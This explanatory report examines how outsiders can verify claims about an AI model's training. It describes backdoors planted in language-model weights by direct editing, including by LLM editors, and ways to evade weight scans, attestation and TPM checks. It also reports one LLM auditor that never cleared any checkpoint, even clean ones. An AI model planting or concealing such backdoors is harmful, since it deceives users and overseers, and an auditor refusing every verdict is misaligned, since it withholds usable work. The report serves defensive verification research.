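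Two other papers from the same month left the editing to a general-purpose language model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave DeepSeek Flash a plain-language description of a backdoor, a few hundred labelled reviews and limited access to the target model, but no editing recipe and no way to compute gradients. The edited models had to call a positive review negative whenever a certain symbol appeared in a certain place. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, were stricter, letting their editors inspect the weights but not run the target model or see any data for its task.

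| Editor | Model edited | Attack success | Effect on ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus, 7 neurons | Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 98.8% or more | Backdoor never fired without its trigger |
| Lazarus, 6 neurons | Qwen3.6-27B | 83.7% | Completed 37 of 88 agent tasks instead of 41 |
| DeepSeek Flash | Three models of 0.8 to 3 billion weights | 99.2% on average | General test scores within 1.7 points |
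| GPT-6 Astra | A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | Accuracy of 94.5% instead of 94.8% |

The success rates are not directly comparable. The Lazarus figures count how often the model predicted the attacker's full command in recorded situations, and Zeng and colleagues say tests with agents acting freely are still needed. Seven neurons were enough for a harmless test command, but when a single edit of the Qwen model had to produce a command in the formats of different agents, it succeeded 26% to 75% of the time. The loss of four agent tasks is also hard to interpret, because the models attempted each task only once. The other two papers tested small models on classification, which is much simpler than running an agent.

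Wang and colleagues also compared editing with the usual way of planting a backdoor, fine-tuning on poisoned data. Both methods succeeded on every triggered example. Fine-tuning changed 99.84% of the model's weights and left its accuracy at 94.0%, while GPT-6 Astra's edits changed 0.02% of the weights and left accuracy at 94.5%. The other four editors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, backdoored a tiny digit-recognition network but did not succeed on all three targets, so backdooring all three still depended on a very capable editor.

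Liu and colleagues needed less for each of their 18 sessions, which took an average of 16.5 minutes on one consumer GPU and cost $1.74 in model fees. They report that routine benchmarks and overall accuracy scores did not reveal the edits, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the totals. Someone could easily make such an edit to the insurance model in the week between writing and signing the checkpoint, and the company's own tests might not catch it.

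### Looking for an edit in the weights

The auditor might look for the edit in the finished file. This is straightforward with an honest copy, because subtracting one set of weights from the other leaves only the edit. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says that reliable detection requires this comparison with the original weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt (Microsoft blog post, quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

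The auditor of the insurance model has no untampered copy, because the operator overwrote it. The base model is available, but legitimate fine-tuning has changed almost all of its weights. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning altered more than 99.99% of the weights. The operator's edit might still stand out by its size. Zeng and colleagues observe that fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas a planted neuron makes large changes to a few groups of weights.

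They used patterns like this to build a detector that needs no reference model. It flagged 91.4% of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of 31 clean ones. The test set was small, and all the edits came from the Lazarus method applied to three base models. The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If a model-sharing site scanned 10,000 checkpoints and 10 of them contained such an edit, the detector would find about 9 and wrongly flag about 970.

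The researchers also asked two language models to audit each checkpoint, with two hours for each audit:

| Auditor | Edited checkpoints it called edited | Edited checkpoints it called clean | Clean checkpoints it called clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 93.2% |

Astra declined to decide on almost every clean model and never cleared any model, clean or edited, so a company that had done nothing wrong could not have used it to reassure an auditor. Opus 5.5 usually recognised clean models but also cleared two-fifths of the edited ones.

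*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for reading the trigger itself from the weights. The method compares a suspect model with its base model and a few clean fine-tunes of the same base, then ranks every token by how unusually the suspect's early layers respond to it. Across 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger every time. But when Khilar trained backdoors with an added penalty for leaving this trace, the method found none of the triggers and the backdoors still worked every time.

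Those backdoors came from training. An operator who edits a finished checkpoint could escape this test without knowing the test exists, because it examines early layers. Lazarus edits the last feed-forward layer, and DeepSeek Flash settled on the model's final block in 17 of 18 sessions. Such edits leave the early layers untouched, so the test would find only the effects of honest fine-tuning there.

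Larger models can also be harder to check. Khilar cites work on a different detector, for poisoned add-on weights, that scored a perfect 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give certain simple networks backdoors that no efficient test of the weights can detect. Later proofs cover other kinds of network, but none that Khilar lists covers a large language model.

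All of these proofs assume an attacker who can construct the weights directly. Khilar cites an argument that backdoors planted through poisoned training data are different, because an inspector can in principle reconstruct any trigger that training can teach a model. An operator with write access to a checkpoint is not limited to those triggers, so they may be able to plant backdoors that are harder to find.

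### Why a second training run gives a different file

The auditor could instead repeat the training and compare the results. Software has an established version of this check, called a reproducible build, in which several people compile the same source code and confirm that they get identical files. If training were reproducible in this way, the auditor could run the published script on the declared dataset and compare the resulting checkpoint's hash with that of the signed one.

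Repeating an ordinary training run does not give exactly the same result, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions can vary. In the FP16 format, numbers just above 2,048 are two apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 does the same. But adding the two 1s first, then 2,048, gives 2,050. A GPU splits large sums among thousands of threads, and in some operations the order depends on which thread finishes first. A different GPU model, number of GPUs or library version can also change the order.

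The differences are tiny at first, but they can grow over 6,000 steps because each step starts from the weights the last one produced. Two honest runs will therefore almost certainly produce checkpoints with different hashes.

PyTorch has settings that force operations to run in a fixed order, which usually slows training. With these settings, the same hardware and the same library versions, an auditor can often repeat a run bit for bit. This requires the company to have planned for it before training and the auditor to have access to matching machines. If the run used ordinary settings, the auditor has to accept some difference and decide how much is too much.

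An auditor can miss a small edit within that allowance by checking only the typical difference across the whole model. Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest repeat of the insurance job gives weights that typically differ from the originals by 0.001. The operator has changed 0.02% of the three billion weights, or 600,000, by 0.05 each. The typical difference (the root mean square) rises only from 0.0010 to about 0.0012, which the auditor could easily attribute to rounding. Checking the largest individual differences would work much better, since each edited weight is off by 50 times the typical amount, although in a real model rounding might also produce some large differences.

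Repeating only part of the run takes less time but can miss an edited intermediate checkpoint. In the insurance job, each segment between checkpoints takes five hours. If the operator edited the step-3,000 checkpoint and left the edited file in place, repeating steps 3,001 to 4,000 from that file would reproduce the step-4,000 checkpoint, apart from rounding. Only repeating steps 2,001 to 3,000 would reveal the mismatch, because it would produce a different file from the one on disk. If the operator restored the original file after the restart, the mismatch would instead be in steps 3,001 to 4,000. An auditor who repeats one of the six segments at random therefore has a one-in-six chance of choosing the one that doesn't match, and even then has to tell the edit apart from rounding.

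## Can the boot record prove that the machine has no administrator?

A boot record can be good evidence that a machine started from an operating system that gives nobody administrator access. This would rule out most of the tampering described so far, which requires root on the training host. But it would not rule out tampering by the people who control the hardware and software underneath that operating system, and they may work for the company making the claim.

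### An image with no way in

A server starts from an image, a file that holds its operating system and programs. Suppose the insurance company builds an image for its fine-tuning job and publishes it. The image has no login program, no remote access and no debugger. Its file system is read-only, lockdown protects the running kernel, and Yama's setting 3 stops any process from attaching to another. The image only starts the training job and writes checkpoints to a separate disk.

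The auditor inspects the image, computes its hashes and compares them with the quote. If they match, the auditor knows that nothing in the running software lets anyone become root. The quote covers only the start of the job, but the auditor can infer from it what was possible during the other 30 hours.

Such an image also makes hashes added after boot more believable. On an ordinary server, anyone with root can extend a register with the hash of a dataset that the job never used. With this image, only its own programs can extend the register, and the auditor has read their code.

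The argument depends on the image having no serious flaws. A bug in the kernel or a driver could still give a program root, as in the GPUBreach attack, without changing the record. The training script needs the same scrutiny, because if the image runs any script the company sends, the company can use the script to edit the weights without logging in. So the script must be part of the image, or the image must hash it before running it.

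### Settings the record has to cover

The kernel's hash alone cannot prove that the machine has no administrator, because the same kernel can start with very different settings. The bootloader passes these settings in the kernel command line, which can turn lockdown off or start a rescue shell with root rights. In the toy scheme, the register holds 46 after the kernel is measured. Suppose the approved command line has the measurement 31, which changes the register to 72. A command line that asks for a rescue shell might have the measurement 32, which gives 73. If nothing measures the command line, the register stays at 46 in both cases.

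| Setting | What could happen if the record leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Kernel command line | The approved kernel starts with a rescue shell or without lockdown |
| Initial file system | A program opens a root shell before the main system starts |
| Contents of the main file system | The machine loads a version that has a login |
| Yama setting | Root can attach to the training process |
| Keys accepted for kernel modules | Someone loads a module that alters the kernel |
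| IOMMU setting | A device writes to the host's memory |
| Start-up data from outside the image | A rented machine creates an administrator account when it starts |

The main file system is too big to hash conveniently at every start. Linux can instead arrange the hashes of its disk blocks in a Merkle tree and check each block when reading it. The top hash usually goes on the command line, so measuring the command line covers every file.

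Cloud providers often let a customer attach account names, login keys or scripts to a new virtual machine, so that one image can serve many purposes. An auditor could approve the image without noticing that it contains a program that reads and applies this data at start-up. The safest image has no such program.

### AICert and "irrefutable proof"

AICert applies some of these ideas to fine-tuning. Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT, built it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI safety. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, presented it as a proof of concept. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes the process:

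1. AICert rents a virtual machine and starts it from a fixed image. Registers 0 to 13 record the boot.
2. It hashes its server's certificate into register 15.
3. It hashes the inputs into register 14.
4. It builds a container with those inputs and fine-tunes the model with Axolotl, an open-source training tool.
5. It hashes the outputs, including the new weights, into register 8.
6. It requests a signed quote covering all the registers and returns this to the user as a certificate.

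This would help the auditor of the insurance model considerably. AICert hashes the weights when training ends, so nobody has a week to edit an unsigned file. The quote also ties those weights to specific inputs and a known image. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, the client software checks the boot registers against known values, and users compare the hashes in registers 8, 14 and 15 themselves.

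The same document promises "irrefutable proof of model provenance", and Aguirre and Millet use almost the same words. They also say the method relies on cryptography instead of a trusted third party. But the technical overview lists two parties users have to trust. One is the cloud provider, which runs the machines and supplies the virtual TPM. The other is AICert itself, because a backdoor in its image, server or client software would undermine the certificate. The code is open source, so outsiders can check it for backdoors, but Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that no third party had audited it.

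AICert therefore offers strong evidence to someone who trusts Microsoft's Azure cloud and AICert's code more than the company that trained the model. The auditor may well have that trust, but evidence that depends on it falls well short of irrefutable proof.

Aguirre and Millet also state that any attempt to modify the machine's state will alter the measured values. This is true of changes to the files that the machine measures at boot, but a running machine can be modified without changing those values, as happened with the altered login program. Whether anyone could alter AICert's machine while it runs depends on what the image allows. The overview describes the image as fixed and open to audit but doesn't mention logins, debuggers or kernel settings.

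Some of the certificate's contents are weaker evidence than others. The computing power figure is whatever the training software reports. Users check many input files by comparing SHA-1 hashes, but since 2017 researchers have been able to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A company that prepares its own dataset could in principle declare one such file and train on the other. Aguirre and Millet say that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also list as a limitation that the project does not yet detect poisoned models or datasets.

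The 2024 version of AICert handled only fine-tuning, on Azure, with data publicly available online. Support for confidential GPUs was planned next. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains AICert. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* notes that it was still under development in August 2025 and warns against using it in production.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple runs an image that allows no administrator access on a large scale. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC), introduced in 2024, answers AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. PCC runs finished models rather than training them, but Apple's engineers had to solve the same problem of keeping their own administrators out.

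Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the servers have no remote shell or interactive debugger, and that nobody can switch them into Developer Mode. They also have no general logging system, because an administrator could use one to collect customers' data. Only the kinds of log entries that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the server.

The servers also accept no new code while they are running. Apple signs a list of all the programs that a particular server may run, and the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads the list so that nothing can change it afterwards. Programs cannot generate new code as they run either. That rule would be awkward for a training server, since much training software compiles code for the GPU during the job.

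Apple publishes the hashes of every production release in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. A customer's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested software appears in that log. The device therefore checks the software before the server receives any data, whereas the auditor of the insurance model examines quotes afterward.

The design covers the hardware as well as the image. Apple builds the servers around its own chips, which include the Secure Enclave and enforce Secure Boot. It photographs the components in high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server and activates a switch that detects tampering. Each server receives a certificate for its keys only after several Apple teams have checked it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process.

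Outsiders can inspect the software but still rely on Apple for the hardware. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argues that the attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach's *Mind the Gap* similarly observes that Apple's control of the hardware from manufacture to operation prevents third-party verification. If Apple used such servers to make a claim about a model's provenance, it would be both the prover and the maker of the security chip.

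In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a combination of NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors that support confidential VMs, and Google's Titan chip. Titan holds a server in reset until it has verified the boot firmware, according to ACM Queue.

Apple uses more than the confidential VM to keep Google's administrators out. It extends its ban on privileged access to the host's firmware and operating system. It also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware, in which nobody can alter old entries undetected, and requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak customers' data. Apple planned to phase in these protections over the summer of 2026.

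### The hypervisor and the virtual TPM

On a rented virtual machine, the TPM is usually a program called a virtual TPM, or vTPM. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical host, provides one to each virtual machine. As with a real chip, a program inside the virtual machine can only extend the vTPM's registers. But the host's administrator controls the vTPM itself and could make it report 46 no matter what the machine had booted.

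The host's administrator can also read and change the memory of an ordinary virtual machine. An image without a login keeps the customer's administrator out of the training job, but the host's administrator still has full access. AICert therefore lists the cloud provider as a trusted party.

A confidential VM removes much of this power. Intel's version also keeps measurements in its own registers, outside the hypervisor's control. A quote based on those registers does not depend on the integrity of the vTPM.

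Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach write that attestation shows what code is running but still doesn't show where. The companies that make these processors assume the machine is in a trustworthy data centre, so they don't promise protection against attackers with physical access. Someone who extracts the attestation key from a processor could sign false reports for a machine with no protection.

Physical attacks have become more practical. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* reported that an attacker who controls the server and inserts a device between the processor and its memory can feed old encrypted data back to a confidential VM on either Intel or AMD processors. A stranger would struggle to do this in a guarded data centre, but the server's owner can open the machine and take their time.

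### Resetting a discrete TPM

A physical TPM can also fail against someone who can open the server. Some TPMs, called discrete TPMs, are separate chips on the motherboard, and others are part of the CPU package. Measured boot assumes that the registers return to zero only when the whole machine restarts. Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) tested that assumption in *Not Discrete Enough*, using a desktop motherboard and a laptop with discrete TPMs.

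They reset each chip electrically while the computer kept running, then replayed the entries they needed from the event log into the empty register. One entry was missing from the log because they had started a different operating system, so they worked out how the firmware computes it and added it. The TPM then released the key to an encrypted Windows disk, as if Windows had started normally. The attack worked on both machines and took about ten minutes. A researcher had reset an older generation of TPM in a similar way 18 years earlier.

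The weakness that Werling and colleagues studied in stolen laptops should also affect attestation. In the toy scheme, the owner starts the server with an altered kernel and then resets only the TPM, which returns the register to 00. The owner then extends the register with 17, 42 and 58 to bring it back to 46. The chip will sign that value together with the auditor's fresh nonce, and replaying the log will give the same value. An auditor would normally ask for more registers than the researchers had to rebuild, but the log from one clean boot contains the hashes for all of them.

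Encrypting the connection between the TPM and the processor does not help, because the attacker is sending the chip valid commands. A PIN protects a stolen laptop, but it does not help an auditor because the server's owner would know it. Werling and colleagues recommend TPMs built into the processor package, which have no external reset for an attacker to trigger. The auditor should therefore check what kind of TPM the server has, as well as whether the TPM's certificate is genuine.

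### Management controllers and the Eclypsium study

Most servers contain a second small computer called a baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets staff manage the server remotely. According to *DEFCON34 LightsOut*, slides from a 2026 security conference, it can switch the power on and off, act as the keyboard and screen, supply a disk to boot from and install new firmware. The BMC runs its own software, so a server image without a login does not restrict it.

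Measured boot protects well against some of these powers. A different boot disk or new firmware will change the registers at the next start, and a keyboard is of little use on a machine with no login. A device that can write to the host's memory after boot is a greater danger.

NVIDIA calls the management controller "a potential compromise plane" and notes that ordinary security monitoring often does not cover it. Its DGX H100 servers, which companies use to train AI models, rely on such controllers. Outsiders sometimes get into management controllers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from several manufacturers and found about 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet.

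In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published a study of attacks on AI models through these lower layers. Garland (2026) describes it in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* as a demonstration in partnership with NVIDIA. Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), writes that a sufficiently privileged component can change a model in memory after the usual checks have finished. It calls the result an "integrity gap" between what the machine loaded and what is producing the answers.

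Researchers remotely altered the weights of a running model and raised its estimate of the chance that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, a tampered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack takes less than a minute, according to *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026).

It also requires access to the management controller or to a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. Certain protections must also be off, as Kalaycı (2026) explains in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the host's memory. Lyakhov, in *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, had already shown how to bypass Secure Boot on an NVIDIA DPU and attack the host from there.

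NVIDIA replied that strong memory protections block this route. That is compatible with Eclypsium's result, which depends on those protections being off. An auditor can check whether the measured image turns on the IOMMU and whether anyone can turn it off later. If it stays on, a compromised DPU has much less access. Eclypsium sells integrity monitoring for AI data centres (Eclypsium, 2025), so it has a commercial interest in these findings, but two independent hardware security experts reviewed them for CNN and judged them credible.

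The study tested models while they were answering questions. A training job on a similarly unprotected host would be exposed to the same kind of write, and the next checkpoint would include the altered weights.

### Owned and rented hardware

These weaknesses matter most when the prover controls the layers beneath the image. The usual division of control looks like this:

| Layer | Rented virtual machine | Rented physical server | Prover's own server |
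|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of image | Prover | Prover | Prover |
| Hypervisor and vTPM, if any | Cloud provider | Prover | Prover |
| Management controller | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Prover |
| Physical access to chips | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Prover |

If the insurance company rents a virtual machine, the company's administrator cannot rewrite the vTPM or open the server. To get around an image that has no login, the company would need a software flaw or help from the cloud provider's staff. A large provider has many customers and little to gain from falsifying one company's training record, so the auditor may reasonably trust it. The provider is less independent if it trained the model itself or has a large investment in the company that did.

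A company that rents a server faces some risk from previous customers. Eclypsium found in 2019 that an attacker could plant code in a server's management controller, and that the code stayed there when the next customer took over the machine. An honest company could therefore make a false claim without knowing it.

If the company owns the server, one person may be able to log in to the management controller, configure the DPU and open the case, even if the image has no administrator in the ordinary sense. Such an image would protect against a careless employee or an intruder with only network access, but it is poor evidence that an owner willing to tamper with the hardware has not done so.

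Before relying on a cloud provider, an auditor has to know that the machine is in that provider's data centre. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach compare two ways to prove this. In Intel's method, the provider signs a statement that a particular processor belongs to its fleet, and each attestation from that processor includes an identifier that the auditor can match to the statement. This method does not cover the hypervisor.

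The other method, from the research company Flashbots, also ties the confidential VM's measurements to those of the host's TPM. On a rented physical server, the customer runs the host, so the method uses dynamic launch to check the hypervisor. It is harder to deploy, but the auditor would learn more from it.

Both methods depend on the provider's inventory being accurate. A dishonest provider could remove a server from the building, and the server would keep producing valid proofs until the signed statement expired or someone updated the records. A company with its own data centre could sign such statements about the servers there, but the auditor would have no more reason to believe them than the original claim about the model.

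## Which provenance claims rest entirely on trusting the prover?

On a host with measured boot and an administrator who has root access, every provenance claim rests entirely on trusting the prover, except the claim about which firmware and kernel started the machine. Several of the other claims would have real support if the host ran an image that gave nobody root access. But a claim that something did not happen, such as that the model was not trained on other data, would still depend heavily on trusting the prover.

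Outsiders take most statements about AI training on trust. *ExclaveFL* (2024), a paper about models that several organisations train together, calls this "reputational trust". A revised version cites, as an example, OpenAI's statement that its data processing for GPT-5 "includes rigorous filtering". Someone who can only send the model questions cannot check that.

### Eight claims about one model

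Suppose the insurance company gives its auditor eight statements about the model, together with the two matching quotes. Each statement gets one of three grades:

- Boot record: the quotes support the claim on this host.
- Attested image: the quotes would support the claim if they identified an image that had no administrator and hashed the relevant files itself. An ordinary host does not meet that condition, so the auditor has only the company's word.
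- Prover's word: an important part of the claim would lack support even with such an image.

Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose for a training run, such as the learning rate and the number of records per step.

| Claim | Grade | Reason | Tampering that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This firmware and kernel booted | Boot record | Each stage hashes the next before running it | Resetting the TPM alone, or falsifying a virtual one |
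| This script ran | Attested image | The script loads after the kernel, and root can record its hash without running it | Changing the process's memory or a library |
| The job used these hyperparameters | Attested image | The program keeps them in memory that root can change | Altering the learning rate for an hour |
| The job used this dataset | Attested image | A hash shows that the file existed, not that the job read it | Swapping records after the hash |
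| The company used no other data | Prover's word | The record of one job does not cover earlier training or other machines | Adding undeclared records, or training on them beforehand |
| Training took this much computing | Prover's word | The training software supplies the figure, and the company may have done other runs | Editing the log or leaving out runs |
| These evaluation results are real | Prover's word | A model can earn a genuine score on a test it has already seen | Editing the results, testing another model or training on the test questions |
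| This checkpoint came from this run | Attested image | Root can rewrite the file | Editing the weights before anyone signs them |

The auditor therefore has evidence for one statement, the boot claim, and must trust the company on the other seven. Even that evidence is doubtful if the company owns the server and can reset its TPM.

An attested image could support part of the claim about how much computing the company did. If the image counted 6,000 optimizer steps, the auditor would know that the company did at least that much work, but not whether it had also abandoned ten runs on other servers. Aguirre and Millet expect competitive pressure to give developers many reasons to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes they made along the way.

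Evaluation results have a similar problem. An attested image could run a test on the finished model and sign the score, but the company might have trained the model on the test questions. Aguirre and Millet point out that the company could also submit one model for audit and then offer customers another.

The company could also choose which score to report. Suppose it trains the model 20 times with different random seeds, and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will average about 1.9 points above the mean. If the company reports only that run, the score is genuine but the training method looks better than it is.

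### Why negative claims are the hardest

A company can support the claim that it used a dataset by producing the dataset and a trustworthy record of the training job reading it. The claim that it used nothing else requires evidence about every time the model could have learned from other data, and some of that training may have happened on machines the auditor does not know about.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public data trust, describes a developer who trains a model first on privately scraped data and then on the trust's data. A record of the second stage could be completely accurate without revealing the first.

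The auditor of the insurance model can narrow this gap by checking that the job started from the published base model. This check would require an image that hashes the starting weights, and the claim would then cover only the fine-tuning. The auditor would still have to trust whoever released the base model about the data used to train it. A model has no earlier training only if it started from random weights, which the auditor can check if the company declares the seed.

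Aguirre and Millet write that AICert lets outsiders confirm that fine-tuning used the specified data and nothing else. The claim is reasonable for the fine-tuning job if AICert's image keeps everyone out while the job runs, but it does not extend to the model the job started from.

Choi and colleagues met the same difficulty when designing tests of a developer's account of its training data. One test uses a language model's tendency to do slightly better, for a while, on records it has just trained on than on similar records it has not seen. The verifier looks for this improvement in a sample of the declared records, using the saved checkpoints. The improvement will be weaker than expected if the developer skipped many of those records. But the test cannot detect records the developer secretly added, because the declared ones will still look normal and the verifier cannot test the added ones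 without knowing what they are.

In an experiment with a small GPT-2 model, the researchers added undeclared data to one of the 18 segments between checkpoints, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data from a collection of computer code. The test detected neither addition. However, the weights had changed more than usual during that segment, and repeating the segment exposed the mismatch. A modest amount of extra data in only a few segments would still escape detection.

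A developer can also lie about which weights it started training from. In the simplest case, it claims that the finished weights were the starting weights, which leaves no training to explain. A verifier therefore has to restrict which starting weights it accepts before any other check is worth doing.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) left to future research the problem of verifying that a developer did not use a given dataset or record. The most direct recent attempt is Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026). Their system records every weight update in a signed chain and repeats a small random share of the updates, so undeclared training is likely to break the chain.

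The fast version of Liu and Sharma's system still requires trust that the developer cannot forge or modify an obfuscated program that runs alongside the training job. They give their attacker full user-level control of the job, but the operator of a training server has root, which allows more control. The verifier also needs the full starting state of the run, so the chain cannot show what happened before that state.

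### A rogue employee and a dishonest company

An operator who tampers with a training run may be acting against the company or on its instructions, and the two cases need different defences.

A rogue employee works inside an organisation that wants its claims to be true, as in ByteDance's account of its former intern. The employee has to hide the tampering from colleagues, who can examine the machines and have every reason to. A dishonest company wants to mislead outsiders. Its administrator may not need to tamper with anything, because the company can train on whatever it likes and sign a false statement.

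Three common safeguards work well against the employee but do little to stop the company:

| Safeguard | Against a rogue employee | Against a dishonest company |
|---|---|---|
| Logs kept off the host | The employee cannot erase entries that have reached another team's machine | The company controls both machines |
| Two-person approval | The employee needs an accomplice | Managers can tell both people to approve |
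| Separate signing staff | The employee cannot sign an altered model | Managers can tell the signers to sign it |

Two-person approval makes tampering much less likely when administrators decide independently. Suppose a company has 20 administrators, each with a 1% chance of being willing to tamper with a run. The chance that at least one is willing is 18%. The chance that at least two are willing is only 1.7%, and those two would still have to find each other. If a manager orders the tampering, the administrators' decisions are no longer independent, and a second approval adds almost nothing.

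If the employee edits a checkpoint before handing it to separate signing staff, they can detect the change only if the training job sent them the checkpoint's hash directly and the employee could not alter that hash in transit.

These safeguards are more useful against a dishonest company when someone outside it holds one of the roles. For instance, the auditor could receive log entries as they occur. This would stop the company from rewriting them after a dispute begins, though it could still send false ones.

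### How SLSA treats administrators

Software companies have dealt with a version of this problem for years. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for recording how someone built a piece of software. A build turns source code into a finished program, much as training turns data and code into weights. SLSA distinguishes the tenant, who requests a build and chooses its steps, from the administrator, who runs the build platform.

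SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | What someone must do to forge the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build happened | Write a false one, which is trivial |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Carry out a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and from its signing keys | Exploit a flaw that is beyond most attackers |

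Even level 3 mainly protects against tenants. SLSA states that it does not cover compromise of the platform itself, for example by a malicious insider. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes an attacker altering a build in progress through the access a platform gives engineers to fix faults on build machines. It advises customers to reject records from a platform unless they trust its controls on administrators, such as two-person approval and audit logs, which guard against a rogue employee.

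An earlier version of the guidance, SLSA's *Verifying build platforms*, says that administrators can run any code on the platform, obtain its signing keys and log in to builds remotely. It suggests asking how many employees have such access and what would stop them from abusing it. The platform's provider can publish its own answers or have an outside auditor certify them. Without an audit, the customer is again relying on the provider's word.

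When the insurance company trains on its own server, it is both tenant and administrator in SLSA's terms. Isolating the tenant from the signing keys gives the auditor little protection, because the company still controls the keys as administrator.

SLSA states that it does not address organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, though it can reduce insider risk within an organisation the customer trusts. Its example is SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious. SLSA can make such behaviour easier to discover when the source code is public, but it offers no solution when the source is closed.

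The specification is also weak on negative claims. A level 3 record must list every parameter the tenant supplied, but its list of dependencies (the other software that went into the build) only has to be a best effort. The build may also call services outside the platform. By analogy, a training job that met level 3 could fetch undeclared data over the network, and its signed record might not mention it.

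A working draft of SLSA's *Build Environment track* adds evidence about the machine. Its second level uses a virtual TPM to show that the machine booted from the expected image, and its third requires a confidential VM. The draft warns that malicious software with privileged access inside the machine might bypass these protections. It also makes the image's supplier responsible for disabling the maintenance tools that cloud providers use for remote access. The "attested image" grade depends on much the same condition. The draft mentions a possible fourth level that would check integrity while a build is running.

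### Whom Atlas trusts

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) is also meant to cover dishonest producers. It records a model's history from data preparation to deployment. Each stage runs inside a confidential VM, where a program hashes the stage's inputs and outputs and signs a record of what happened. Each record includes the hashes of the earlier records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace the model's history. The records go into a log that nobody can edit undetected.

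The design treats three parties as possible attackers: computing providers, sites that distribute models, and producers of datasets and models. Spoczynski and colleagues recognise that a producer may lie about its inputs to avoid regulation and may collude with the computing provider. This is a much harsher assumption than SLSA makes.

Atlas still assumes that the hardware and cryptography work correctly, that participants manage their keys well, and that the verifiers are honest. It also requires trust in the transparency service, which runs the log and keeps the correct hashes for each producer's files. Spoczynski and colleagues expect both independent parties and model vendors to run such services. If the insurance company ran its own, the auditor would be trusting the party whose claims Atlas is supposed to check, so the auditor should insist on an independent service.

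Spoczynski and colleagues argue that the log makes undeclared inputs and deliberate omissions detectable, but they do not test this with an attack. Their argument is sound for training inside the recorded stages. But if the company trains on private data elsewhere and then brings the result into Atlas as a starting model, the log will contain an accurate hash of that model and no history for it. A verifier could reject any input without a history, but that would rule out most of the models and datasets available today.

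The Atlas prototype fine-tuned two fairly small language models and added less than 8% to training time. It protected data moving between the CPU and GPU but lacked full attestation of the GPU, a gap the researchers expected confidential GPUs to close. Atlas leaves physical attacks out of scope, so it too is exposed to physical tampering by the company that owns the server.

### What a signed but unproven claim is worth

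The auditor might still reasonably ask the company to sign all eight statements, because the company could not later deny making them. If one is false, a customer or regulator can hold the signed statement against the company. SLSA level 2 relies on the same effect. Forging a record at that level may be easy, but it takes a deliberate act, which is meant to deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs.

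Choi and colleagues assume a prover of this kind, who lies only if the lie will probably go unnoticed. A company that cares only about money will lie if

G > q × L

Lying is profitable for a prover when the gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of exposure times what exposure would cost. Suppose an insurance company would gain $1 million by hiding an edited checkpoint and lose $5 million if caught. An auditor who repeats one of a training job's six segments at random has at best a one-in-six chance of finding the edit. The expected loss is then at most about $0.8 million, so the company still profits from lying. Repeating two segments can raise the expected loss to about $1.7 million, which is more than the gain. A signed claim with a clear penalty can therefore make a fairly weak check much more effective.

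A single counterexample is also enough to refute a negative claim. A former employee might produce the undeclared dataset, or the model's behaviour might reveal it. The obvious technical test is membership inference, an attempt to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular record. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that this is not sound evidence, because nobody can show how often the test would give a false positive.

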